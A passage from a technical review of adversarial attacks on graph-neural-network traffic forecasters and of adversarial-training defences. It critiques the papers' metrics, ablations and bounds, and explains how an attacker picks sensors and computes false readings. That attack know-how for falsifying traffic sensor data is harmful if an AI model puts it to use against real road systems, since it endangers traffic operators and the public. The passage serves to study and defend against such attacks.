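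Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Ants*, describe a more plausible attack. Their attacker hijacks the connection between the sensors and the server that runs the model, and adds or removes links in the graph data as they pass through. The attack changes links only at the time steps where this does the most harm. In the headline result, it succeeded 94.5% of the time with under 1% of links changed, but the task was recognising human actions from the movements of a skeleton, where the links are sent with the data. An ordinary traffic forecaster receives only readings over that connection, not links. Ran and colleagues assume that the attacker leaves the readings untouched, but in road traffic anyone with that access could falsify them directly.

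## Attacking chosen sensors without knowing the future, 2022

The attacks of 2021 dealt with not knowing the future by fixing a direction in advance, towards the opposite traffic state or towards a jam. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, Liu, Liu and Jiang presented an attack that uses the forecaster's own predictions in place of the unknown future values. Their attacker has the model and uses its gradients to choose the 10% of sensors whose readings currently matter most, then computes false readings for those sensors alone. On PEMS-BAY, the attack raised Graph WaveNet's MAE from 1.98 to 6.13 mph, more than twice the 2.88 mph error from forecasting with the historical average.

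### A forecast in place of the truth

The attacker lacks both the newest readings and the future ones. Liu, Liu and Jiang assume that the newest readings may be missing because production systems update at intervals, and they fill the gap with the forecaster's prediction from earlier data. This also lets the attacker work out how to change a reading before the sensor sends it. The estimate loses little accuracy, since Graph WaveNet's error five minutes ahead is only 0.95 mph on PEMS-BAY.

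For the future values, the attacker runs the forecaster on the estimated readings $\tilde{X}$ and adds random noise to the result. This gives the surrogate label:

$$\tilde{Y} = f_\theta(\tilde{X}, W) + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim U(-\varepsilon/10,\ \varepsilon/10)$$

The noise $\delta$ has a separate value for each sensor and time step, between plus and minus a tenth of the perturbation budget. Liu, Liu and Jiang add it to vary the direction of the attack, but it also avoids the zero gradient that the clean forecast alone would give.

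The row of three sensors shows what the noise does. All readings and forecasts are 60 km/h, the attacker controls only B, $\varepsilon$ is 15 km/h and each step is 3 km/h. Suppose the noise produces surrogate labels of 61 for A, 59.2 for B and 60.5 for C. Raising B's reading by 1 km/h raises the three forecasts by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the total squared error changes at a rate of

$$2\,\big(0.2 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.5)\big) = 0.36$$

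The rate is positive, so the attacker raises B's reading to 63. The forecasts become 60.6, 61.8 and 60.6, and the rate rises to 3.0, so every later step also raises the reading. After five steps, B's reading is 75 km/h and its forecast is 69.

With different noise, the first rate could have been negative, and the attacker would have lowered B's forecast instead. The noise sets the direction more or less by chance, and the remaining steps push the forecast as far as possible from where it started. Like Zhu and colleagues, the attacker maximises the forecast's movement, but without deciding beforehand whether to raise or lower it.

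### Scoring the sensors

Liu, Liu and Jiang call their score time-dependent node saliency. It measures how strongly the loss responds to each sensor's readings, and the attacker computes it as follows:

1. Run PGD on all sensors at once, starting from the estimated readings and pushing the forecasts away from the surrogate labels.
2. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to every reading and average it over a batch of 64 input windows.
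3. Set all negative entries to zero, then combine each sensor's remaining entries into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Pick the sensors with the highest scores, up to the sensor budget $\eta$, which is 10% of the network in the main experiments.

As a formula, the score of sensor $i$ is

$$m_i = \Big\|\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} \nabla_{X_i} L\big(f_\theta(X'_j),\, \tilde{Y}_j\big)\Big)\Big\|_2$$

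The third step seems to be a mistake, because ReLU discards every reading that the attacker should lower. Liu, Liu and Jiang use it to keep the score from being negative, but a square root of summed squares can't be negative anyway. In the three-sensor example, noise of the opposite sign would make the gradient at B negative, and B would score zero, although lowering its reading does just as much harm as raising it. Taking the absolute value would avoid the problem.

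Averaging over a batch has a similar drawback. If raising a sensor's reading increases the loss in one window but lowering it increases the loss in the next, the two gradients partly cancel. Liu, Liu and Jiang tried batches of 8 to 128 windows and found the attack fairly stable, but weaker when the batch was too large, which they attributed to too much smoothing. Batching also makes it less clear in what sense the score depends on time. Sixty-four consecutive windows span more than five hours, and an attacker working live wouldn't yet have most of them.

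A more serious difficulty is that if the chosen sensors change with the traffic, the attacker needs control of every sensor that might enter the top 10%, which could be far more than 10% of the network. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun avoided this problem by looking for a sensor worth attacking at any hour. Changing the set of sensors makes more sense for an attacker who has already entered the operator's data network, but such an attacker would have little reason to stop at 10%.

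### Computing the false readings

The second step is masked PGD, with the surrogate label in place of the true future and the chosen sensors as the mask. The attacker starts from the estimated readings, takes five steps of 0.1 on the 0–1 speed scale, and adds the resulting change to the true readings when they arrive. Liu, Liu and Jiang also test a variant with momentum, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to the current one so that a single odd gradient doesn't reverse the direction.

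Together, the two steps take few passes through the network compared with the diffusion attack's 60,000 queries. An attacker who has the model could easily finish within five minutes.

Sending the false readings to the operator is harder. Each input window holds 12 readings per sensor, and the attacker computes changes to all of them, but in a live attack the operator would already have received 11. The next window drops the oldest reading and adds a new one, and the algorithm computes a fresh set of changes for the whole window. A reading can therefore take up to 12 different false values in the experiment, while a real sensor reports it once. To carry out the attack as tested, someone would have to rewrite the operator's stored data before every forecast. An attacker at the sensor could choose only the newest value each time, which would probably do less damage.

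### Versions with the true future and without the model

In the white-box version, the attacker uses the true future values and latest readings, so it doesn't need the estimates or surrogate labels. Liu, Liu and Jiang use this version to train a more robust forecaster.

In the black-box version, the attacker computes the false readings on a surrogate model trained on either the original training data or the target model's outputs for queries. Liu, Liu and Jiang use STAWNET (spatial-temporal attention WaveNet), which adds attention to a WaveNet design. Their target is Graph WaveNet, so the two models are probably more alike than an outsider could count on. Poudel and Li ran a harder test by attacking traffic models through a network built for images.

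The table gives Graph WaveNet's MAE in mph on PEMS-BAY, with 10% of sensors altered. Betweenness ranks sensors by how many of the shortest routes between other sensors pass through them.

| How the attacker picks sensors | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.98 | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| At random | 4.99 | 6.15 | 4.24 |
| Most links | 4.91 | 6.15 | 4.36 |
| PageRank | 4.86 | 6.16 | 4.47 |
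| Betweenness | 5.16 | 6.17 | 4.49 |
| Saliency | 6.13 | 6.47 | 4.56 |

The clean error differs slightly for the white-box test because Liu, Liu and Jiang retrained the model for it. Without access to the model, the attacker still more than doubles the error, but the increase is only about 60% of what a grey-box attacker achieves. Ranking sensors by saliency is hardly worthwhile there, since betweenness gives almost the same result and requires only a road map.

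These errors are for forecasts an hour ahead, and the error without an attack is close to the 1.95 mph that Wu and colleagues reported. All three saliency attacks make Graph WaveNet less accurate than the historical average.

### How little the true future adds

The white-box attacker gains surprisingly little from knowing the future. Liu, Liu and Jiang also measured how far the attack moves each forecast from its clean value, which they call the local error, although it is an average over the whole network. In the grey-box test, forecasts moved by 5.16 mph on average and forecast error rose by 4.16 mph, about 81% of the movement. In the white-box test, forecasts moved by 5.50 mph and forecast error rose by 4.44 mph, again about 81%.

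This is probably because the attack moves the forecasts so far. A push towards the true value still increases the error if it is more than twice the clean error. Here the average movement is more than two and a half times the average clean error, so guessing the wrong direction usually still increases the error. Even a white-box attacker can't turn all the movement into error, because one false reading affects many forecasts and may push some of them towards the truth.

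METR-LA is the dataset where knowing the true future might have helped the attacker, because the strongest version of the attack raised the MAE only from 6.35 to 7.94 mph. The attack changed forecasts by 2.88 mph on average, less than half the clean error, and only 55% of that change added to the error. Liu, Liu and Jiang report white-box results only for PEMS-BAY, so readers cannot tell from this work how much better an attacker who knew the true future would have done on METR-LA.

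Missing data could explain the unusually high clean error of 6.35 mph on METR-LA. Liu, Liu and Jiang's error formula averages over every sensor and test window, including missing readings. If the data record a missing reading as zero, a sound forecast of 60 mph counts as an error of 60 mph. One such reading in 20 would account for the whole gap between 6.35 mph and the 3.53 mph that Wu and colleagues reported for forecasts an hour ahead. These zeros would also hide some of the attack's effect, since lowering a forecast at those points would reduce the measured error.

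The ranking of the attack's two versions also reversed on METR-LA. The momentum variant produced the 7.94, while the PGD version that worked best on PEMS-BAY reached 7.72, below the 7.89 from ordinary PGD on randomly chosen sensors. The best simple method, attacking the sensors with the most links, reached 7.90. The momentum variant's lead of 0.04 mph over that method is too small to show that saliency helped.

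### What 67.8% measures

The abstract of the work claims a performance degradation of up to 67.8%. Readers would normally take this to mean that the error rose by about two-thirds, when in fact it more than tripled. Liu, Liu and Jiang divide the increase by the attacked error:

$$\frac{6.133 - 1.975}{6.133} = 67.8\%, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad \frac{6.133 - 1.975}{1.975} \approx 210\%$$

Dividing the increase in error by the attacked error makes severe attacks look alike, because the result can never reach 100%. Tripling the error gives 67%, and multiplying it by ten gives 90%. Relative to the clean error, the white-box attack raised the MAE by 219% and the black-box attack by 131%, while the increase on METR-LA was 25%. The paper's own formula gives 68.7% for the white-box attack and almost 87% for an attack on another model in the appendix, so 67.8% is not the maximum.

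The same practice affects the comparisons with simpler methods. The stated 15.8% improvement on PEMS-BAY is the new attack's 0.97 mph lead over betweenness with ordinary PGD, divided by the new attack's own result. This comparison leaves out a stronger method, betweenness with momentum, which reached 5.53 mph. The new attack beats that method by about 11%.

The percentages also obscure the fact that the attack adds more error to longer forecasts. The MAE rises by 3.00 mph for forecasts five minutes ahead and by 4.16 mph for forecasts an hour ahead. The degradation reported by Liu, Liu and Jiang falls from 75.9% to 67.8% only because the clean error doubles over the same span, not because the future becomes harder to estimate, as they suggest.

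### How much the choice of sensors matters

The new attack differs from the simpler ones in how it chooses sensors and how it calculates the false readings. The small table combines Liu, Liu and Jiang's main results with those of their ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. The figures are grey-box MAEs on PEMS-BAY in mph. "Ordinary PGD" appears to mean that the attacker computes changes as if every sensor were under attack, then applies only those for the victim sensors.

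| Sensors | Ordinary PGD | PGD on the chosen sensors only |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 4.99 | 5.90 |
| 10% with the highest saliency | 4.60 | 6.13 |

With randomly chosen sensors, the better method of calculating false readings adds 0.91 mph to the error. Choosing sensors by saliency adds another 0.23 mph, but with ordinary PGD it weakens the attack. An attacker who chooses sensors at random but tailors the false readings to them gets about 94% of the full increase in error.

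The white-box results support this. An appendix table lists the same figures for the simpler methods under the name of the new PGD variant, which suggests that all the white-box attacks used it and differed only in the choice of sensors. Choosing sensors by saliency beats the best alternative by 0.30 mph, or 5%.

Such small gaps could be due to chance, because the 2022 attack figures include no measure of variation. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, attacked an undefended Graph WaveNet again and averaged five runs. With 20% of PEMS-BAY's sensors altered and the same $\varepsilon$, the MAE rose from 1.78 to 6.42 mph for random sensors and to 7.82 mph for the most salient sensors. The standard deviations under attack were 0.82 and 0.74 mph, about three times the 0.23 mph gap in the ablation.

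If the runs were independent, the 2023 gap of 1.40 mph is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Liu, Zhang and Liu also found that saliency did more damage than random selection on flow data from PeMS-D4. The MAE was 22 vehicles per five minutes without an attack, 85 with random sensors and 106 with saliency. But it isn't clear that the choice of sensors explains the difference. If they gave the simpler methods ordinary PGD, as the grey-box tests of 2022 did, the comparison again mixes the choice of sensors with the way the perturbations are calculated. A larger gap at 20% of sensors than at 10% is hard to explain without that second factor, because the earlier work found that saliency's advantage shrinks as the attacker controls more sensors.

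The results also depend on the forecast horizon. The simple methods in the next table choose sensors at random or by links, PageRank or betweenness, and all use ordinary PGD. The last column divides the root mean square change in the forecasts under the saliency attack by their mean change.

| Horizon | Clean MAE (mph) | Best simple method (mph) | Saliency attack (mph) | Movement, RMS ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
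| 5 min | 0.95 | 3.83 | 3.95 | 3.3 |
| 10 min | 1.14 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 3.2 |
| 15 min | 1.27 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 3.2 |
| 30 min | 1.62 | 3.47 | 4.66 | 2.2 |
| 45 min | 1.89 | 3.73 | 5.29 | 2.0 |
| 60 min | 1.98 | 5.16 | 6.13 | 1.9 |

The full attack has almost no advantage up to 15 minutes ahead, but it does 19% to 42% more damage from 30 minutes on. The ratio in the last column suggests why. If the forecasts at a tenth of the sensors all moved by the same amount and the others did not change, the ratio would be $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, as it is at the short horizons. At those horizons, the attack seems to spoil little more than the forecasts at the altered sensors, so it matters little which sensors are attacked.

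The ratio falls at longer horizons, which means that the damage spreads to other sensors. If only the forecasts for the 32 victims moved, each would have to move by 52 mph to produce the hour-ahead average of 5.16 mph across 325 sensors, so most of the damage at that horizon probably falls on sensors that the attacker never touched. A victim's influence on other sensors therefore matters at that horizon. This fits how the model works, because a forecast for the next five minutes depends mainly on the sensor's own latest reading, while traffic an hour from now depends on conditions further away.

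In 2026, Zhang found no consistent benefit from choosing sensors by saliency. In tests with five sensors on two models and two datasets, choosing the sensors with the most links caused the largest error in three cases, and random choice did in the fourth. On METR-LA with STGCN, for example, the MAE was 40.2 mph for the most-linked sensors, 38.3 for saliency and 29.7 for random ones. Unlike the 2022 test, Zhang's used a fixed score averaged over many windows and measured the error only at the targeted sensors. The results still apply to an attacker targeting a specific stretch of road, who apparently doesn't need gradients to choose sensors.

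### Other forecasters

The appendix repeats the grey-box test on three more models, including ASTGCN, which combines graph convolution with attention over sensors and time, and MTGNN, which learns the links between sensors without a predefined road graph. The table shows the MAE on PEMS-BAY in mph. The eight simpler attacks each combine one of four ways of picking sensors with either ordinary PGD or its momentum variant.

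| Forecaster | Clean | Random sensors, ordinary PGD | Best of the eight simpler attacks | Saliency with PGD | Saliency with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 5.53 | 6.13 | 5.67 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.61 | 9.34 | 10.26 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.29 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 5.77 | 14.96 | 16.03 |

Every model's error at least doubles under every attack, so the weakness isn't specific to one architecture. The benefit of a better attack method varies widely between models. On ASTGCN, all ten attacks end within 0.12 mph of each other. The ratio of root mean square to mean movement is 3.4 for that model, so here too the attack seems to affect mainly the altered sensors, and the choice of sensors can't make much difference.

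On STGCN, attacking the sensors that PageRank ranks highest, instead of random ones, raises the error from 5.79 to 9.61 mph, slightly above the error from the saliency attack with PGD. PageRank needs only the road graph, so an attacker could choose these sensors without seeing the model.

MTGNN is the most striking case, with an average error of 16 mph under the momentum attack, nearly three times the best result of any simpler method. Its ratio of root mean square to mean movement is only 1.5, so the damage reaches most of the network. A model that learns its own links may rely on a few sensors for many of its forecasts, and saliency would identify those sensors. That can't be the whole explanation, because Graph WaveNet also learns links and is far less affected. Liu, Liu and Jiang did not run the ablation on MTGNN, so the improved PGD could equally be responsible.

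The STGCN results contain an error. The RMSE listed for both saliency attacks is 5.17 mph, which is lower than the MAEs of 9.34 and 10.26, but an RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE of the same forecasts. The clean RMSE is also 5.17 mph, so it was probably copied into the wrong rows.

### Half the speed range

All these results depend on a perturbation budget of half the speed scale, which in a photograph could turn a black pixel mid-grey. Liu, Liu and Jiang don't give the range in miles per hour, but if the scale tops out at 70 mph, the attacker can change a reading by up to 35 mph. A sensor on a clear road where traffic is moving at 65 mph could then report 30 mph.

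The results suggest changes of this size. The attack moves five-minute-ahead forecasts by a mean of 3.24 mph across the network. If nearly all of that movement occurs at the 10% of sensors that were altered, as the ratio suggests, their forecasts move by about 32 mph on average.

Liu, Liu and Jiang nevertheless describe the constraint as "human imperceptible" and the changes in their opening example as slight. People don't view speed data as they would a picture, so the equivalent test is whether an operator's checks would detect the change. A drop of 35 mph that the neighbouring sensors don't share would stand out on any plot of the data. The formula also limits only the distance from the original value, so a sensor in a 15 mph jam could report an impossible −20 mph, and one on a clear road could report 100 mph. Zhang rejects this kind of limit, arguing that an attacker sets a sensor's reported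 value rather than adding a small amount to the real one.

A smaller budget would be easier to defend as realistic, and Liu, Liu and Jiang did vary $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.9. The RMSE rose at first and then fell slightly, and they attribute the fall to clipping. If they kept the other settings at their defaults, as they say, clipping can't explain a fall above 0.5. Five steps of 0.1 can't move a reading by more than 0.5, so a higher limit no longer constrains the attack, and the experiment doesn't test budgets above half the scale. The noise in the surrogate labels does grow with $\varepsilon$, however, and may account for the slight decline.

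Five steps may also be too few. Zhang ran a similar attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on a corridor of five sensors and found that the error kept growing until somewhere between 20 and 40 steps. The figures from 2022 could therefore understate what an attacker with the same budget can do.

### The bound on the change in output

Liu, Liu and Jiang also prove a limit on how far their attack can change a forecaster's output:

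$$\big\|Z^{(L)} - Z'^{(L)}\big\|_2^2 \;\le\; (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

The left side is the squared change in the output of layer $L$, summed over all sensors. Here $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch their input, $\beta$ is the same for the activation function, and $C$ is the largest number of links at any sensor. The proof bounds the change one layer at a time. At the input, $\eta$ sensors have changed by at most $\varepsilon$ each. In each layer, a sensor adds up values from at most $C$ others, so a change can grow by a factor of at most $\lambda\beta C$, or $(\lambda\beta C)^2$ when squared.

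Realistic numbers show how loose the limit is. Take $\lambda = \beta = 1$, at most five links per sensor, four layers, and the 32 altered sensors of PEMS-BAY with $\varepsilon = 0.5$:

$$5^{8} \times 0.5^2 \times 32 = 390{,}625 \times 8 = 3{,}125{,}000$$

PEMS-BAY has 325 sensors and 12 forecast steps, which gives 3,900 forecasts. If an attack moved every forecast across the whole scale from 0 to 1, the total squared change would be 3,900. The theorem's bound is 800 times this maximum, so it places no useful limit on the attack's effect. With five links and four layers, the bound would fall below the maximum only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.43.

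The correct bound for the attack as tested is 12 times as large, at 37.5 million. The last line of the proof treats $\varepsilon$ as a limit on the combined change to a sensor's 12 readings, while the experiments let each reading change by $\varepsilon$. The proof also covers only graph convolutions and ignores the layers that combine readings over time.

Liu, Liu and Jiang conclude that a forecaster's robustness is related to the number of altered sensors, the perturbation budget and the largest number of links. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the damage, which can rise without the damage itself rising. The experiments are better evidence for the effects of the number of altered sensors and the budget, but neither the theorem nor the experiments test the effect of adding links.

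The bound is loose because the proof counts every link at full strength, whereas a forecaster usually takes a weighted average. In the row of three sensors, B's forecast draws on three readings, so $C$ is 3. If B's reading changes by 15 km/h, the forecasts change by 3, 9 and 3 km/h, and the square root of the sum of squares is about 10 km/h. The bound for one layer is 45 km/h. If the operator runs the model four times, feeding the forecasts back in each time, the bound rises to 1,215 km/h. The actual change can't exceed 15 km/h after any number of runs, because averaging never increases the total change.

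## Adversarial training for traffic forecasters, 2022–2023

Alongside the theorem, Liu, Liu and Jiang tested adversarial training as a practical defence. The operator attacks the forecaster throughout its training and adjusts it to predict the true traffic from the false readings. This cut Graph WaveNet's error under attack on PEMS-BAY from 6.15 to about 2.5 mph. At the data-mining conference KDD in 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liu presented reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT), which uses a second neural network to decide which sensors to attack during training. RDAT's errors under attack are usually a little lower than those of ordinary adversarial training, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

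### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the smallest error on recorded traffic. Adversarial training looks for those that give the smallest error after an attacker has altered the readings as harmfully as the budgets allow:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t}\; \max_{X'_t}\; L\big(f_\theta(X'_t),\, Y_t\big)$$

The sum runs over the training windows. As before, $X'_t$ may differ from the true readings by at most $\varepsilon$, and at no more than $\eta$ sensors. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network of this size, so the operator approximates it, one batch of windows at a time:

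1. Choose the victim sensors, for example 10% of the network at random.
2. Run PGD on their readings, using the forecaster's current parameters and the recorded future traffic.
3. Keep those false readings fixed and adjust the parameters so that the forecasts come closer to the true future.

The forecaster changes after every batch, so the operator has to compute new false readings each time. With five PGD steps, an update takes about six forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

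For a linear forecaster, the inner problem has an exact answer. If $S$ is the set of victim sensors, the largest error the attacker can cause is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \big|w^\top(x+\delta) - y\big| \;=\; \big|w^\top x - y\big| + \varepsilon\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|$$

Adversarial training therefore minimises the clean error plus a penalty for relying on the sensors under attack.

The row of three sensors shows how this affects the weights. With the original weights of 0.6 for B's own reading and 0.2 for each neighbour's, a change of 15 km/h moves B's forecast by 9 km/h if the victim is B and by 3 km/h if it is A or C. If the clean forecast is correct and each sensor is the victim equally often, the mean squared error is (81 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 33. With equal weights of one third, the forecast moves by 5 km/h whichever sensor the attacker picks, and the mean squared error is 25. Training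 on random victims thus favours spreading the weights more evenly. Training on the worst victim favours it more strongly, because the squared error for that victim is 81 with the original weights and 25 with equal weights.

Spreading the weights evenly makes the forecaster less accurate when nobody is attacking, because B's own reading is normally the best guide to its next one. The model can also become more robust by using live readings less and the time of day more, but this brings its forecasts closer to the historical average, which is less accurate.

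### The first test

Liu, Liu and Jiang trained Graph WaveNet on attacked readings, once with victim sensors chosen at random and once with victims chosen by saliency score. They then attacked 10% of the sensors in the white-box setting, selecting them in the four ways named in the table's headings. The table gives the MAE on PEMS-BAY in mph, with standard deviations where they reported them.

| Training | No attack | Random | PageRank | Betweenness | Most links |
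|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.03 | 6.15 | 6.16 | 6.17 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial, random sensors | 2.12 | 2.54 ± 0.025 | 2.55 ± 0.038 | 2.57 ± 0.028 | 2.54 ± 0.028 |
| "Mixup" | 2.31 | 2.75 ± 0.013 | 2.76 ± 0.024 | 2.75 ± 0.009 | 2.78 ± 0.023 |
| Adversarial, saliency | 2.09 | 2.47 ± 0.004 | 2.45 ± 0.008 | 2.45 ± 0.002 | 2.45 ± 0.007 |

An attack on random sensors adds 4.12 mph to the undefended model's error but only 0.43 mph to that of the model trained on random victims. Even under attack, all the defended models have a lower error than the historical average, whose error is 2.88 mph. Liu, Liu and Jiang also tried L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and report that it failed.

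The test of the defence leaves out the paper's own saliency attack, even though that attack did the most damage to the undefended model. It covers only four simpler attacks, which gave almost identical results.

Choosing the training victims by saliency lowers the attacked error by another 0.07 to 0.11 mph, but this gain may be less reliable than the small standard deviations in the table suggest. When Liu, Zhang and Liu trained with random victims in 2023, the standard deviations over five runs were 0.14 to 0.16 mph against the same four attacks, four to six times as large as in 2022. The saliency advantage under the random attack also shrank, to less than 0.01 mph. The 2022 standard deviations may come from repeating the attack on a single trained model, which would not show how much training runs differ.

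### Mixup and TRADES

Liu, Liu and Jiang, and later Liu, Zhang and Liu, compared their methods with defences from image classification. Mixup, in its original form, blends pairs of training examples and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixup needs no adaptation for a forecaster, because the average of two speeds is a speed. If one window shows 60 km/h followed by 62, and another shows 20 followed by 18, an equal blend shows 40 followed by 40. It is less clear why this would help against an attack, since blending changes all the sensors together and never produces a road where one sensor's reading is inconsistent with the others.

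Liu, Liu and Jiang use the name Mixup for a different method. According to their appendix, they trained the forecaster on a random selection of clean and attacked windows, without blending them. Its clean error of 2.31 mph was the highest in their test, although one would expect training on clean windows to keep it low. They give no spread for the clean errors, so this could be the result of one unlucky training run. Liu, Zhang and Liu describe blending pairs of windows, but they don't say whether the pairs included attacked windows. The pairs probably did, since the resulting model had an error of only 2.30 mph under the saliency attack.

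TRADES is harder to transfer. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for classifiers, which output a probability for each class. Its loss has one term for accuracy on the clean input and another for how much an attack changes the output:

$$\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\, \max_{x'}\, \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The designer chooses $\beta$ to balance accuracy against robustness. A traffic forecaster outputs a speed for each sensor, not probabilities, so the KL term is undefined. Liu, Liu and Jiang left TRADES out, saying that it can't be applied directly to regression, the prediction of numbers.

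The adaptation is fairly simple, however. If each forecast is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence between the clean forecast $\hat{y}$ and the attacked forecast $\hat{y}'$ is $(\hat{y}-\hat{y}')^2/2\sigma^2$. The clean term becomes $(\hat{y}-y)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so the common factor drops out and the loss is

$$(\hat{y}-y)^2 + \beta\,\max_{x'}\,(\hat{y}-\hat{y}')^2$$

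The inner search, like an attack that starts from the clean forecast, needs a little random noise at the start because the gradient of the second term is zero when $x' = x$.

Liu, Zhang and Liu compared TRADES with other methods in 2023, but they give no formula for their version and cite a different paper for the method. Under the saliency attack, it did worse than ordinary adversarial training, with an error of 2.94 mph compared with 2.20 mph. On images the order is reversed. *DAT* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a classifier trained with TRADES labelled 52.8% of attacked images correctly, compared with 51.3% for one given ordinary adversarial training. The traffic version had a low clean error and a high attacked error, which is what a small $\beta$ would produce. Its poor result may therefore be due more to the setting of $\beta$ than to the method.

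### Why 10% of sensors worked better than 80%

Liu, Zhang and Liu found that a forecaster became more robust as the share of sensors altered during training fell. They chose the sensors at random and kept the strength of the test attack the same. They had expected the best protection to come from altering as many sensors as possible, an approach that might appeal to an operator who doesn't know where an attack will come. The training loss was also unstable with 80% of sensors altered, but it settled down with 10%.

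They attribute the poor result to overfitting, meaning that the model became too specialised to the particular sensors attacked in training. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up, which selects a new 80% of sensors to attack at every step. Almost every sensor is therefore under attack most of the time, so there is no particular set to specialise in. A training-loss curve also cannot show overfitting, which is a gap between performance on training data and on new data.

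The linear case suggests another explanation. If each sensor is a victim with probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$p\,\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.8 makes the penalty for using live readings eight times as large, so training pushes the model towards ignoring them. A higher $p$ also leaves fewer correct readings to compare. When B reports 45 km/h and both neighbours report 60, a forecaster can take the middle value and ignore B, but if two of the three readings are false, the middle value can be false too. At 10%, most sensors have mainly accurate neighbours, so the model can learn to compare them, whereas at 80% it can learn little from the comparison.

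Liu, Zhang and Liu also found that attacking new, randomly chosen sensors throughout training worked better than attacking a fixed set with the highest PageRank or the most links. With a fixed set, the model can learn to discount those sensors and remain unprepared for false readings from others.

### A network that picks the sensors

Choosing the attacked sensors at random keeps changing which ones are attacked, but many of them will hardly affect the forecast. Liu, Zhang and Liu wanted to train on the 10% of sensors where an attack would do the most damage in the current traffic. There are more than $10^{44}$ ways to choose 32 of PEMS-BAY's 325 sensors, so they trained a second neural network, called the policy network, to make the choice.

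The policy network first converts the past hour of readings into a list of numbers for each sensor, using layers much like Graph WaveNet's. A decoder based on attention then picks one sensor at a time. At each step it combines the average of all the lists with the list for the sensor it picked last, scores every remaining sensor against that combination, and turns the scores into probabilities. Sensors already on the list get a probability of zero. The probability of a whole selection $\Omega = (\omega_1, \dots, \omega_\eta)$, given the traffic $s$, is the product of the steps:

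$$p_\phi(\Omega \mid s) = \prod_{k=1}^{\eta} p_\phi(\omega_k \mid s,\, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_{k-1})$$

The decoder's design comes from work on route planning, where a network also chooses stops one at a time.

To train the policy network, Liu, Zhang and Liu reward it for selections that increase the forecaster's error. The error alone would be a misleading reward, because it falls as adversarial training makes the forecaster more robust, and good selections late in training would seem worse than poor ones early on. They therefore subtract the error that a baseline selector causes:

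$$r = L(\Omega^{\text{policy}}) - L(\Omega^{\text{baseline}})$$

The baseline is the saliency method, so the policy network receives a positive reward only when attacking the sensors it selects does more damage than attacking the most salient ones.

In the row of three, a false drop of 15 km/h at A moves the forecasts for A, B and C by 12, 3 and 0 km/h. If the clean forecasts are correct, the mean squared error is (144 + 9 + 0) / 3 = 51. The same drop at B moves the forecasts by 3, 9 and 3 km/h, which gives a mean squared error of 33. If the policy network picks A and the baseline picks B, the reward is the difference, 18. If training later halves the forecaster's sensitivity, the two errors fall to 12.75 and 8.25 and the reward falls to 4.5. The reward is still positive, so the policy network keeps learning to prefer A.

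Choosing a sensor is a yes-or-no decision, so there is no gradient that shows how a slightly different choice would change the reward. Liu, Zhang and Liu use REINFORCE, a standard method for this situation. It samples a selection, observes the reward, and makes that selection more likely in proportion:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha_\phi\,(r + c)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\Omega \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha_\phi$ is the step size and $c$ is a constant. If A and B start out equally likely, then with a step size of 0.01 and $c = 0$, a reward of 18 for picking A raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.54. The constant doesn't change the average update, because the expected value of $\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi$ is zero.

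To save time, Liu, Zhang and Liu compute each reward by adding random changes between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to the selected sensors instead of running PGD, so the policy network learns which sensors matter under random noise. Many of the same sensors will matter under an optimised attack, but an attacker who controls several sensors can make their effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes largely cancel.

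Training has two stages. In the first, the policy network and a forecaster train in alternation. In the second, the policy network is frozen and selects victims for a newly initialised forecaster, which trains on PGD attacks. Freezing the policy network takes less computation, but the network can no longer adapt to the new forecaster's remaining weaknesses. Its selections vary only with the traffic and reflect what damaged the first forecaster.

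### The remedy for forgetting

Liu, Zhang and Liu name a further difficulty, the "forgetting issue". Since the victims keep changing, the forecaster may lose the robustness it gained against earlier ones. Their remedy is self-distillation. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the forecaster itself as it was one epoch earlier, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The full loss is

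$$\big(f_\theta(X') - Y\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(f_\theta(X') - f^{\text{teacher}}(X)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$ in the main experiments. The student sees the attacked readings $X'$, while the teacher sees the clean readings $X$.

Liu, Zhang and Liu say that the current model learns from the previous one's experience with attacks. The formula doesn't really support this, because the teacher never processes an attacked window, so its behaviour under attack can't pass to the student. Completing the square shows what the extra term does. Apart from a constant, the loss equals

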